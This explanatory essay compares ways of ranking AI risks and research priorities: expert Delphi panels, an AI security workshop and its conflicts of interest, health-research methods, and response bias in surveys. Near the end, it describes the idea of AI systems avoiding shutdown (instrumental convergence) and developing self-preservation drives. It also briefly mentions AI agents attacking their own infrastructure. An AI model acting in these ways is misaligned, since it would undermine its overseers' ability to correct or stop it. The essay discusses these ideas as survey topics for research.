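The financial scale also had a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Six experts who tested the questionnaire thought the original $10 billion threshold for the level above "severe" was too low, so the team raised it to $100 billion but left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion. One panel member asked which level to choose for a loss in between. Saeri and colleagues decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the task harder, but they could perhaps have extended "severe" to $100 billion.

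Experts also had to decide how much of the harm to attribute to AI. One described a formula for estimating kidney function that overestimates it in some patients, who may then die waiting for a transplant. The definitions did not settle whether to count all those deaths or only the ones that the best available alternative would have prevented. A reader, Vasco Grilo, raised a similar question under Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, an online summary by one of the study's authors. He wondered whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes and not just AI. If not, he suggested, experts might be associating AI with dangers that it had not increased.

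These problems affect the probabilities more than the ranking, because experts rated every risk on the same scale, but they affect some risks more than others. The financial threshold is easy to apply to fraud, which already has a measurable annual cost, and harder to apply to a slow loss of trust in institutions, which is hard to measure in money. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may find some kinds of harm easier to picture than others.

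In MIT Sloan's press release, Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, says people would find risks of this size intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The comparison is reasonable for a 10% chance of a million deaths, but less convincing if much of that 10% reflects the chance of fraud losses and lost wages.

### Why the choice of average matters

The chances of catastrophe in the table are means, which can be far from a typical expert's estimate. If five experts put the chance at 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 60%, the mean is 19.6%, but the median, or middle estimate, is 5%. Raising the highest estimate from 60% to 99% would increase the mean to 27.4% and leave the median unchanged.

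Other averages give results in between. Leaving out the highest and lowest answers gives a mean of 12.3%. Some forecasters convert probabilities into odds and take the geometric mean, which gives 8.5% here. A writer could therefore report the same five opinions as a one in five chance or a one in twenty chance.

The mean is still defensible. If we had no idea which of the five experts was right and weighted them equally, we should put the chance at 19.6%. The median would stay at 5% however strong the two worried experts' reasons were. The mean also suits answers that spread 100 points over several levels, because the mean points always add up to 100. The median points may not add up to 100. For example, if three experts each put all their points on a different level, the median for every level is zero.

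But readers who want to know what most of the panel believed also need the median. Saeri and colleagues report only means for the chance of catastrophe, and they say that experts disagreed sharply about how many points to put on the catastrophic level. If a minority gave it very high numbers, as in the invented example, the typical expert's estimate was well below the published mean.

### What changed between rounds

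The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Before revising their answers, participants could see charts of the group's ratings, other people's anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. An AI system wrote at least some of the summaries. One summary, on AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, lists 12 comments explaining people's ratings, although 125 panel members had claimed expertise in that risk. A few people who wrote a lot could therefore have considerably influenced the others.

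The questionnaire also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made keeping an answer easier than changing it. An unchanged rating could mean that the expert had considered and rejected the other arguments, or had just clicked through.

The paper and its supplement contain no figures on how far ratings moved between rounds, but the supplement quotes some experts who changed their ratings and others who did not. One expert raised the rating for schools and universities from "minimally vulnerable" to "highly vulnerable" to risks from interacting AI agents after reading other people's comments. Another still gave regulators little responsibility for fraud, arguing that holding them responsible would be like holding judges responsible for crimes. The team selected these quotations to illustrate different arguments, so the quotations cannot show how common either reaction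 was.

The lack of information on how ratings changed between rounds is a serious gap in a Delphi study, because the rounds are its main advantage over an ordinary survey. If ratings barely moved, a single survey would have produced much the same result two months sooner. If they moved a lot, readers would want to know whether they moved towards the original majority or towards a minority with good arguments. The team has published its data, so other researchers may be able to find out.

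The group's average could also change because people leave. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, a high share for such a long questionnaire. Suppose eight experts put a risk at 10% and two put it at 60%. If the two leave and the organisers drop their answers, the mean falls from 20% to 10% and the disagreement disappears, although nobody has changed their mind. Saeri and colleagues do not report whether the experts who left had different views from those who stayed.

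### Where disagreement remained

Saeri and colleagues did not apply their consensus rule to severity, because it does not suit points spread over several levels. Participants' disagreement about severity was mostly about extreme outcomes. It was especially large for misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare, where experts have few past cases to go on. On misalignment, some participants expected AI agents to be able to carry out long cyberattacks by 2030, while others thought that current AI systems could not have goals of their own.

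AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer, fitted the scale particularly badly because none of the ten kinds of harm included harm to AI systems. One expert thought the risk almost certainly amounted to nothing, but that if it was real, the suffering could far exceed that of all factory farming. The team left the topic out of its main charts and warned readers not to interpret the low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

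The panel also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. The experts considered AI users and the wider public most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among industries, they considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

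The panel agreed much more often about high vulnerability than about moderate vulnerability. It reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating was 5, compared with 14% where it was 3. The consensus rule may explain part of this difference. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that about half the panel or more answered 5, so the requirement for exact matches is already close to being met, which isn't guaranteed with a median of 3. But "within one point" covers three possible answers around a median of 3 and only two around a median of 5, which makes consensus on a 5 harder to reach. The difference is so large that experts probably did agree more about the extreme cases.

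Some of the disagreement about responsibility would remain even if everyone had the same facts. One expert argued that cloud providers should do more about biased AI because they decide which models and checking tools to offer, and at what price. Another thought that holding them responsible would mean giving up users' privacy. More research might show how much influence cloud providers have, but not how much privacy people should give up. Saeri and colleagues similarly describe disputes about vulnerability as mostly factual and disputes about responsibility as mostly about values.

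### Severe risks and useful remedies

The study ranks risks, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask which research or other measures would reduce them. It has something like the IAPS survey's importance score but no tractability score, so a funder cannot conclude from it that research on dangerous capabilities deserves more money than research on false information.

How tractable a risk looks when we compare the two scenarios depends on how we measure the improvement. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks under pragmatic mitigations, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, but as a share of the original risk, it fell by 44% for dangerous capabilities and 58% for competitive dynamics.

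Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why some risks fell more than others. Experts may have thought those risks were easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or they may have started from a higher level. One participant wondered whether people tended to lower their estimates by a round number, such as 5 or 10 points. Because each expert imagined their own set of measures, a funder could not tell what to pay for even from a large reduction. Competitive dynamics, for example, might respond better to an agreement between governments than to any invention from a laboratory.

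Experts who specialise in a danger may also overestimate it. The team notes that domain experts often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters do. It still preferred domain experts because comparing 24 technical risks requires knowledge that most forecasters lack.

An earlier Delphi study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2021), dealt with research priorities directly, though in a much narrower field. It asked experts which questions and methods should come first in research on predicting how AI will develop. The highest priorities included how to check forecasts before all the outcomes are known, how to make forecasts useful for decisions, and how good the available measures of AI performance are. These are easier to turn into research projects than a category such as "power centralisation". But the panel compared topics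 only within forecasting, so its answers cannot show whether forecasting deserves funding more than, say, protecting models from theft.

### A Delphi study that looked for disagreement

In a policy Delphi, a variant that Murray Turoff described in 1970, the organisers try to bring out the full range of options and the assumptions behind them, rather than get the panel to agree. This suits questions without a single correct answer, such as how strictly a government should regulate AI.

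Ojanen and colleagues used this approach to study the future of AI governance in Europe. In April 2024 they invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two people answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, with 12 answering both, so 29 people took part in all. Only two respondents to the first questionnaire and one to the second worked in industry, so it is not very surprising that 80% of the panel disagreed or strongly disagreed with letting companies regulate themselves.

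Unlike in an ordinary Delphi round, the organisers of the second round admitted new participants, asked mostly new questions, and referred to the earlier results only in general terms. They did this to hear more views and to explore specific policies. But nobody could revise an earlier rating after seeing the others' answers, so the study cannot show whether discussion would have changed anyone's mind. The study is more like two linked surveys than like the MIT study.

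The questionnaire often had separate questions about how desirable and how likely something was, which was its most useful feature. For example, 86% of respondents thought it desirable to have strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. With a single question about whether such institutions were a "priority", some experts would have answered yes because they wanted them, and others no because they did not expect them.

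Ojanen and colleagues found more agreement, or at least more neutrality, than they had expected. Much of the disagreement appeared only in the written comments. Respondents gave similar numerical ratings to the risks of AI, but some were thinking of near-term harm to society and others of long-term threats to human survival.

When respondents ranked several aims of AI governance, they put transparent, fair and trustworthy systems first, safety evaluations of advanced models second, and citizen participation last, although several had stressed its importance in their comments. Some complained that many of the options were hard to rank because they seemed equally important. The organisers dropped ranking questions from the second round and asked people to rate each option separately.

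## Workshops that score a shortlist

*AI Security Priorities*, published by Gekker and colleagues in July 2026, ranks measures against AI dangers, whereas the MIT team ranked only the dangers themselves. Its ranking is limited to AI security, the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, which includes protecting models from theft, finding out whether they help attackers, and containing AI agents that might attack the computers they run on. RAND, which developed the Delphi method, ran the project with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems.

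### From interviews to a list of projects

The researchers invited 30 senior experts to scoping interviews and spoke to five, including one each from the US and British governments. They drew up a list of 60 possible projects from their interview notes.

Fourteen people then attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They suggested more projects, and the researchers removed duplicates, which left 68. Each participant rated the projects for importance from 1 to 5, and small groups then discussed the reasons for the ratings. Gekker and colleagues do not mention a second round of ratings, so the discussion probably came too late to change the scores, unlike in a Delphi study. The workshop helped complete the list, but the ranking came from what was in effect a very small survey.

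Seven other experts, out of about 20 invited, judged how much effort each project would take, including money, organisational complexity and the need for coordination. Each expert did the scoring in a video call of about an hour, so anyone who scored all 68 projects had less than a minute per project. That may be enough time to see that writing a glossary takes less effort than designing a secure chip, but it is hardly enough to estimate the size of the difference.

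Finally, two researchers counted the existing efforts on each project by searching papers, reports, company blogs and software repositories from roughly the past five years. They included only efforts aimed specifically at the project and large enough to make substantial progress, which ruled out student work and hackathon demonstrations.

### The cost-effectiveness formula

Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted them to a steeper scale. A rating of 1 became −10, 2 became 0, 3 became 1, 4 became 10, and 5 became 100. (The negative value presumably means that the project would do harm.) They based these numbers on the wording of the guide that participants used. They then calculated:

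cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Suppose a project scores 40 for importance and 4 for effort. If nobody is working on it, its cost-effectiveness is 40 ÷ (4 × (0 + 1)) = 10. If four groups are already working on it, its cost-effectiveness is 40 ÷ (4 × (4 + 1)) = 2. The "+ 1" stands for the new project a reader might start, which gets an equal share of the total value.

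The steep scale has unequal steps, unlike the IAPS promise score. Some security projects may well do ten times as much good as others, and an ordinary five-point scale would hide that difference. The drawback is that one 5 counts as much as ten 4s.

Equal sharing is a reasonable assumption for some projects. For example, a fifth website with security advice adds little to the first four. The assumption suits confidential computing less well, because chip makers, cloud providers and AI developers each have to do part of the work, and progress by one can make the others' work more valuable. The formula also gives broad projects lower scores, since more existing work fits under a broad heading. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count confidential government and company projects, so some areas probably look more neglected than they are and score too high.

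### The two top tens

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | Hub for AI security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information on threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for AI agents |
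| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models for AI that attacks its own infrastructure |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information on threats and incidents |
| 7 | Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | Technical security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model parameters | Analysis of how AI abilities could affect society |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | Standard terminology |
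| 10 | Risk management framework for AI agents | Government background checks on sensitive staff |

The published lists for importance and cost-effectiveness share two areas, information sharing and the risk management framework for agents. Before the researchers edited the lists, the only project in both top tens was auditing, which ranked eighth for importance and second for cost-effectiveness. The researchers then merged three projects on information sharing, which moved the agent framework up from 11th to 10th for importance. They also left auditing out of the cost-effectiveness list because it was already in the importance list, and added background checks, which had ranked 11th.

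The paper's explanation of these steps mistakenly lists two projects, auditing and the agent framework, as making both original top tens, then correctly describes the agent framework as 11th for importance. The mistake does not affect the final 18 areas, but a funder who wants a project that does well on both criteria would have to check the appendix to see how well auditing did.

One winner, the deterrence strategy, would be a detailed and largely classified US policy, plus a shorter public position, on how the government would respond if a foreign state stole or sabotaged American AI. Sanctions are one possible response. The other winner, the hub, would be an open collection of security guidance and training materials. It scored much lower than the strategy for importance (8.75 against 46.89) but higher for cost-effectiveness (2.29 against 0.18).

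Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, about 3.8 for the hub and about 260 for the strategy. The published tables do not show how much of that difference comes from effort and how much from existing work. A funder would want to know, because a hard project needs a different response from one that many people already work on.

Which list to use depends on what the reader can do. Three engineers with a free month could start the hub, but they could not commit the United States to sanctions. Gekker and colleagues write that only senior officials can drive the core of that work, although independent researchers could prepare the principles. A government could do both, and it should not delay the strategy just because the hub has a low cost. The same experts could therefore give either answer to someone who asked "What is the top priority in AI security?" without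 giving a criterion.

The researchers included an area in the agenda if it did well on either criterion. They kept confidential computing despite its cost-effectiveness score of 0.02, and the hub despite its low importance. This makes the agenda useful to a wide range of readers, but an area's inclusion is weak evidence of how it compares with the other 17.

### How much depends on one person

Participants could skip projects, so most projects had fewer than 14 raters. The published averages and standard deviations (a measure of spread) are enough to work out the individual ratings for three projects.

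| Project | Ratings of 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Ordinary mean | Importance after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence strategy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 46.89 |
| Confidential computing | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.36 | 42.73 |
| Resource hub | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.75 | 8.75 |

All 11 people who rated confidential computing gave it a 4 or a 5, compared with six of the nine who rated the deterrence strategy. The deterrence strategy still came first because a larger share of its raters gave it a 5. Ranked by the ordinary mean, it would be joint seventh at best. It would also have fallen to seventh on the converted scale if one of the four people who gave it a 5 had given it a 4.

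The hub's ranking is even more fragile. Its importance score is (100 + 10 + 5 + 0 − 10) ÷ 12 = 8.75, and nearly all of that comes from one person. If that person had answered 4 instead of 5, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness about 0.33, dropping it from first place to below background checks (0.48) and out of the agenda.

The conversion may still be right. If the person who gave the hub a 5 had good reason to expect a hundred times the benefit of a 3, an average that ignored this would be misleading. But nobody can tell from the scores whether that person had such a reason or just tended to give high marks. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that the groups were small.

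### Authors who sell what they recommend

Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, model evaluations and audits to AI developers and governments. Two of them co-founded the company and own shares. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. In their disclosure statement, the authors name four of the 18 recommended areas that could expand Irregular's market, including auditing and red-teaming, and three others that could expand Watertight AI's. They do not discuss other employers, although one author works for Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity company.

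Irregular's staff could have influenced the result at several stages. They helped design the interviews and the workshop, wrote some sections with RAND, and reviewed all the others. The workshop scores determined which areas to include, but individual authors then chose which projects to recommend in each area from their own knowledge and experience. The workshop participants did not score those projects.

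RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers who had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect. The reviewers received the full disclosure statement and were asked whether anything in the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the authors with conflicts of interest, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

Gekker and colleagues justify this by citing research showing that reviewers who know about conflicts look harder at methods and conclusions. The best test of that idea, *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), found no such effect. It was a randomised trial with 838 reviewers and 1,480 papers at an emergency medicine journal, and only some of the reviewers saw the authors' declarations. For papers with a declared conflict, reviewers who knew about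 it gave an average quality score of 2.96 out of 5, and those who did not gave 2.85. The difference was small enough to be chance, and closer scrutiny should have lowered the scores, not raised them. Earlier experiments had mostly found that a declared conflict makes readers more sceptical, but they used short, made-up abstracts and participants who knew they were in a study.

UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019), a university news release on the trial, suggests that the reviewers ignored the declarations because they had no clear guidelines on how to use them. RAND's two questions were such guidelines and may well have helped. The trial did not test them, so it does not show that RAND's review failed.

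Reviewers can correct a text more easily than a workshop that is already over. They can ask authors to tone down a claim about the benefits of audits, add an alternative, or explain a step in the scoring, but they cannot find out how a different group of 14 people would have voted. Nor can they add a project that nobody proposed because the organisers had framed the discussion around their own kind of work. Reviewers also may not repeat the calculations, and in this case they missed the mistake about the overlap between the lists.

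The scores give no clear sign of favouritism. Neither first place went to an area in which the authors had declared a conflict of interest. Of the 20 projects with published figures, participants disagreed most about red-teaming and fourth most about auditing. A few people with an interest in these services may have given them high marks while others did not, or the experts may have honestly disagreed. Average scores for each sector might have helped to show which explanation was right.

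Readers who see only a summary may not learn of the conflicts of interest. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* lists assessment protocols among the most cost-effective priorities but does not mention that the company sells assessments.

### Two methods from health research

Health researchers have long had more projects than they can fund, and two of their methods for choosing among them deal with some of the same problems. One is the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. The other comes from the James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative started in 2004 that brings patients, carers and clinicians together in "priority setting partnerships".

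| | *AI Security Priorities* | CHNRI | James Lind Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes items | Researchers, after five interviews, and workshop participants | Dozens of experts | Patients, carers and clinicians, in an open survey |
| Who scores them | 14 people for importance, seven others for effort | Experts, ideally about 50 | Patients, carers and clinicians |
| Role of the public | None, apart from civil society experts | May decide how much each criterion counts | Patients and carers have as much say as clinicians |
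| Businesses with an interest in the result | Helped to design the study and write the text | May help to weight the criteria | May not vote or provide funding |

Rudan, who led the development of the procedure, describes it in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (2025). Experts propose ideas, and the organisers merge similar ones into a list of perhaps 100 to 200. The experts then judge each idea separately on five criteria: whether research could answer the question, whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment or measure, whether people could afford and deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would make health more equal. They mostly answer yes or no. If 40 out of 50 experts say yes on a criterion, the idea scores 80% on it. The overall score is the average of the five percentages.

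With 50 scorers, one person who changes one answer from no to yes raises an idea's overall score by only 0.4 percentage points (100 ÷ 50 ÷ 5), so nobody could lift an idea into first place alone, as one participant did with the security hub. Rudan reports that rankings become very stable with 45 to 55 scorers, several times the number at the workshop. The first exercise, in South Africa, had only six scorers, while *Research priorities in maternal and neonatal health in Africa* involved more than 900 experts. Yes-or-no answers cannot show that one idea would do a hundred times as much good as another. The experts also score a list they wrote themselves, so the method mainly reduces the influence of each person's self-interest and does not remove it.

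The public has a more limited role in CHNRI. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues, 2016) reports that the developers thought most members of the public lacked the knowledge to propose or score research ideas. The public could instead rank the criteria by importance. With five criteria the average rank is 3, so a criterion with a mean rank of 2.47 gets a weight of 3 ÷ 2.47 = 1.21 and counts 21% more than it otherwise would.

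This division of labour is sensible, but organisers have made little use of it. Yoshida and colleagues found that 38 of the first 50 exercises took no input from such outside groups. When organisers did ask for input, it sometimes made little difference. A South African group gave equality 30% more weight, but the top 20 ideas stayed the same.

The James Lind Alliance gives patients much more influence. Its partnerships start by asking patients, carers and clinicians which questions they want research to answer (James Lind Alliance, 2021). An information specialist turns their replies into research questions and checks that existing studies have not already answered them. In a second survey, people choose the ten questions that matter most to them. About 25 questions go to a workshop, where small groups discuss and rank them twice and then agree on a top ten. The process takes 12 to 18 months.

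The organisers count patients' and clinicians' votes separately and give both groups equal weight, however many people in each reply. This can reveal a disagreement that a single average would hide. In a partnership on type 2 diabetes, more than 1,500 people voted on 114 questions, and patients and clinicians ranked them so differently that the organisers sent each group's top ten to the workshop instead of combining the rankings. They also added one question that was a high priority for Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents.

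The guidebook also advises against rating each question on a scale like the security workshop's, because the scores come out too close together. In that workshop, the ordinary means of the ten projects ranked highest for importance run only from about 3.8 to 4.4. The steep conversion spread them out by giving a few people's 5s great influence. Asking everyone to choose ten projects would have forced participants to make the comparisons themselves.

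Under the Alliance's rules, Irregular could not have voted on the priorities or paid for the exercise. Drug companies cannot vote, and neither can researchers who are not also patients, carers or clinicians, because they already have other ways to influence research. An independent adviser chairs the meetings. An AI security exercise would be hard to run under such strict rules, since much of the expertise is in companies that build, attack or defend AI systems. In similar cases, however, the Alliance has let people such as high-street pharmacists advise partnerships without voting. Security companies could likewise propose projects and explain what they involve, but leave the scoring to people who do not sell that work.

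Who would take the patients' place is less obvious. A security failure would harm hospitals that use AI systems and people whose data those systems hold, but few of them could judge a proposal for tamper-proof hardware. They could more easily take the public's role in the CHNRI method and say whether preventing theft by foreign states should count for more than, for example, protecting personal data.

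### What organisers should report

Health researchers also have a reporting guideline for such exercises. *Reporting guideline for priority setting of health research (REPRISE)* (Tong, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) lists 31 items to report, including how organisers chose the participants, why they changed or removed topics, what threshold they used to exclude topics, who funded the exercise, and who had a conflict of interest. The guideline covers only reporting, so an exercise can follow it fully and still use a poor method.

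The security agenda does fairly well by this standard. Gekker and colleagues report the number and sectors of the participants, the formula, the rule for selecting areas and the reasons for merging some of them. Many health studies report less. Tong and colleagues cite a review of 84 exercises on childhood diseases, only 50 of which described how the organisers collected and ranked the topics.

Partnerships under the James Lind Alliance sign a protocol that sets out their aims and methods, and the Australian childhood cancer partnership reported in *What Matters Most* put its protocol online. A published protocol would let readers of a security agenda check whether the organisers chose the steep scale before or after seeing the ratings. Partnerships also publish the questions that did not reach the top ten. Gekker and colleagues give scores for only 20 of their 68 projects, so readers cannot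 tell what most of the other 48 were or how narrowly they missed the agenda.

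## How the choice of respondents changes the answer

In the James Lind Alliance's diabetes partnership, patients and clinicians ranked the same questions very differently. Organisers have collected views on AI safety from groups that differ at least as much, including people who publish machine-learning papers but rarely think about safety, full-time safety researchers, security officials, and people who filled in a public form. Replacing one of these groups with another can change the result a great deal, even if nobody changes their mind.

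### Five ways onto a panel

Personal invitation is the quickest way to recruit experienced people. Gekker and colleagues searched professional networks and organisations active in the field for interviewees with at least five years of senior experience. But organisers tend to know people who work in similar places and attend the same meetings. They can easily overlook critics of the whole approach, or good researchers in countries where they have no contacts, and readers cannot tell whom they missed. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent the full range of views on AI security.

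Choosing respondents by authorship leaves less to the organisers' discretion, because anyone can check who wrote a paper. The IAPS team recruited mostly this way. The method misses people who do not publish, such as an engineer who protects a company's models from theft and whose employer wants the details kept secret. When organisers pick papers by topic, they also mostly reach people who have chosen to spend years on each topic and presumably think it worthwhile.

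Snowball sampling can reach experts the organisers have never heard of, but the first few participants influence who is invited next. Suppose a field has two equally large camps, and an organiser starts with ten people from the first. Everyone nominates the same number of colleagues, 90% of them from their own camp. The first round of nominees is then 90% from the first camp, and the second is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The bias fades with each round, but the third is still about 76% from the first camp, which makes up only half the field.

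The MIT team used self-nomination alongside other channels. Self-nomination lets in people whom nobody else would have nominated, but it also attracts those with strong feelings, spare time or something to promote.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) recruited respondents in the summer of 2018 by approaching randomly chosen attendees of two large AI conferences in Stockholm and a smaller one on human-level AI in Prague. Random selection prevented bias towards acquaintances but could not correct for who attended, and people who travel to a meeting on human-level AI probably take the idea more seriously than most of their colleagues. In Stockholm, 119 of the 286 people who gave an email address completed the survey (42%), compared with 45 of 120 in Prague (38%). These rates exclude people who refused on the spot. The paper prints the rates as 37.5% and 50.6%, which do not match its own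 counts.

### When most people do not reply

A survey can give a lopsided result even if its invitations are balanced. Suppose organisers invite 600 people, half of whom favour more money for a research area. Supporters find the survey more interesting, so 15% of them answer, compared with 5% of the others. Supporters then make up 45 of the 60 respondents, or 75%.

| | Invited | Response rate | Answers |
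|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the area | 300 | 15% | 45 |
| Do not favour it | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Total | 600 | 10% | 60 |

The organisers would report that 75% of respondents favour the area (45 ÷ 60), although only 50% of the people they invited do.

A larger survey would not correct this error. With 6,000 invitations and the same response rates, 450 of 600 respondents would favour the area, which is still 75%. The usual margin of error would shrink from about 11 percentage points to 3.5, making the wrong answer look more precise. That margin accounts only for random sampling variation, not for bias in who chooses to reply.

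The error depends on the ratio between the two groups' response rates, not on the overall rate of 10%. If 10% of both groups had answered, the result would have been 50%. Organisers usually cannot know this ratio, because they would need the opinions of people who did not reply. They can compare respondents with the full list on known characteristics, such as country, employer and field, and give more weight to groups with lower response rates. This works only if the people who answered in each group resemble those who did not.

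Readers can at least calculate how large a difference in response rates between supporters and opponents would erase a majority. If 75% of respondents favour something, supporters must have been three times as likely as opponents to respond for the true share to be 50%. If 55% favour it, supporters need only have been about 1.2 times as likely to respond. Narrow majorities in surveys with low response rates therefore deserve little trust.

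### Authors of machine-learning papers

The largest survey of AI researchers avoids some of these problems by starting from everyone who publishes in the main venues, whatever they work on. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers, collected in the autumn of 2023. One question was whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now, with five possible answers from "much less" to "much more". About 70% wanted more, according to *Expert Opinion*, an online overview of such surveys.

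This is a broad result from people who mostly have no career interest in safety funding. For the true share to be 50%, authors who wanted more safety research would have had to be 2.3 times as likely to respond as the others. But respondents were comparing the ideal amount of safety research with the present amount, so the meaning of their answers depends on what they thought the present amount was. The same overview puts safety at 2% of published AI research. An author who believed that figure might have wanted 4%, while one who thought the share was already 20% might have wanted 30%, and both would have answered "more". The question also covers safety research as a whole, so the answers don't show which area should come first.

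The survey responses are now three years old, and AI has changed a lot since then. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, published a reanalysis of the responses in December 2024 and answered questions about the survey's methods in October 2025, but it does not appear to have published a newer wave.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on a smaller survey, which went to 1,090 people by email and got 111 answers. Most of the people emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers who replied had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship programme with which Field was affiliated.

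Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The groups differed most on the statements about danger.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
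| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100 = 20). The two views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. An organiser could therefore honestly use either figure in a headline.

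The mean for "overstated" across all respondents was 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and fewer than a tenth were safety researchers. Weighting the three groups in the table equally would have lowered the mean to 2.80, slightly below neutral, so the mix of respondents determines whether the average falls on the side of agreement or disagreement.

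Only seven safety researchers seem to have rated the statements, since all nine of their published means are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, for example). The 1.7-point gap between them and the academics on whether risks are overstated is too wide to be chance, but seven people who mostly came through one programme cannot represent a whole profession.

Field describes two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a tool users can control. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that an off-switch will work, and they want AGI sooner. People in the second expect advanced systems to behave more like agents and to develop a drive to preserve themselves. When asked how fast developers should build AGI, 36% of the industry respondents chose "as fast as possible", while most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon".

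The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, compared with 58% for scalable oversight and 33% for the alignment problem. The abstract's statement that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence cannot be right, since at least 37% knew a little about it.

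Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should begin by explaining the basic concepts. This would help if ignorance caused the disagreement. But the correlation between knowing these concepts and worrying about AI could equally arise because people who already worry read more about it, or because sceptics look at a few arguments, find them weak and stop. People may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. An engineer may have thought hard about whether a system would resist being switched off without having met the phrase "instrumental convergence". Safety researchers also knew less than others about some standard tools of machine learning.

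### The same sentence, put to the public

The effect of changing the respondents is easier to see when the wording stays the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compiles surveys that used the same sentence from the *Statement on AI Risk*. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed.

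The undergraduates may have been more sceptical or less inclined to agree with any statement a pollster reads out, or a year of experience with chatbots may have made the danger seem more remote. Part of the difference could also come from who answered the student survey. Still, a 30-point gap on the same statement is larger than many of the differences between research areas that organisers report as findings.

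Everyone who signed the original statement agreed with it by definition. Someone measuring support for it among "people who understand AI" could get 100%, 70% or 40% depending on the group they chose, so they would need to justify that choice without relying on the result.

### Asking people inside the field

Polls of insiders go to people who already work on AI safety and often run organisations in the field. Before a 2023 meeting, Justen, Base and Li, who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), sent questions to 54 such people at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nineteen (35%) replied. All 19 were worried about catastrophic risks, so the poll could not have measured whether such worry is common.

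Justen and colleagues advised readers to treat the results as the opinions of safety experts "well-known to experienced CEA employees", and added that people had filled in the survey quickly. Most questions were about staff and strategy. Respondents thought the field most needed more information security experts, whom both technical and governance workers ranked first or joint first. For technical research, respondents suggested more testing and auditing capacity and more demonstrations of how alignment can fail, but they did not rate each other's suggestions.

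Respondents chosen for their similar views still disagreed on some questions. They estimated what share of the money and talent in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, should go to AI safety, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 100%. Some favored an intense push over the next year or two, while about eight preferred to pace themselves over five to ten years.

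In February 2026, the organisers of an upcoming summit for leaders in existential risk work asked attendees which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources. Of the 58 whose answers to this question became public, only 15% put technical safety research among their three choices. It came tenth of 14 options, well behind advocacy and policy work.

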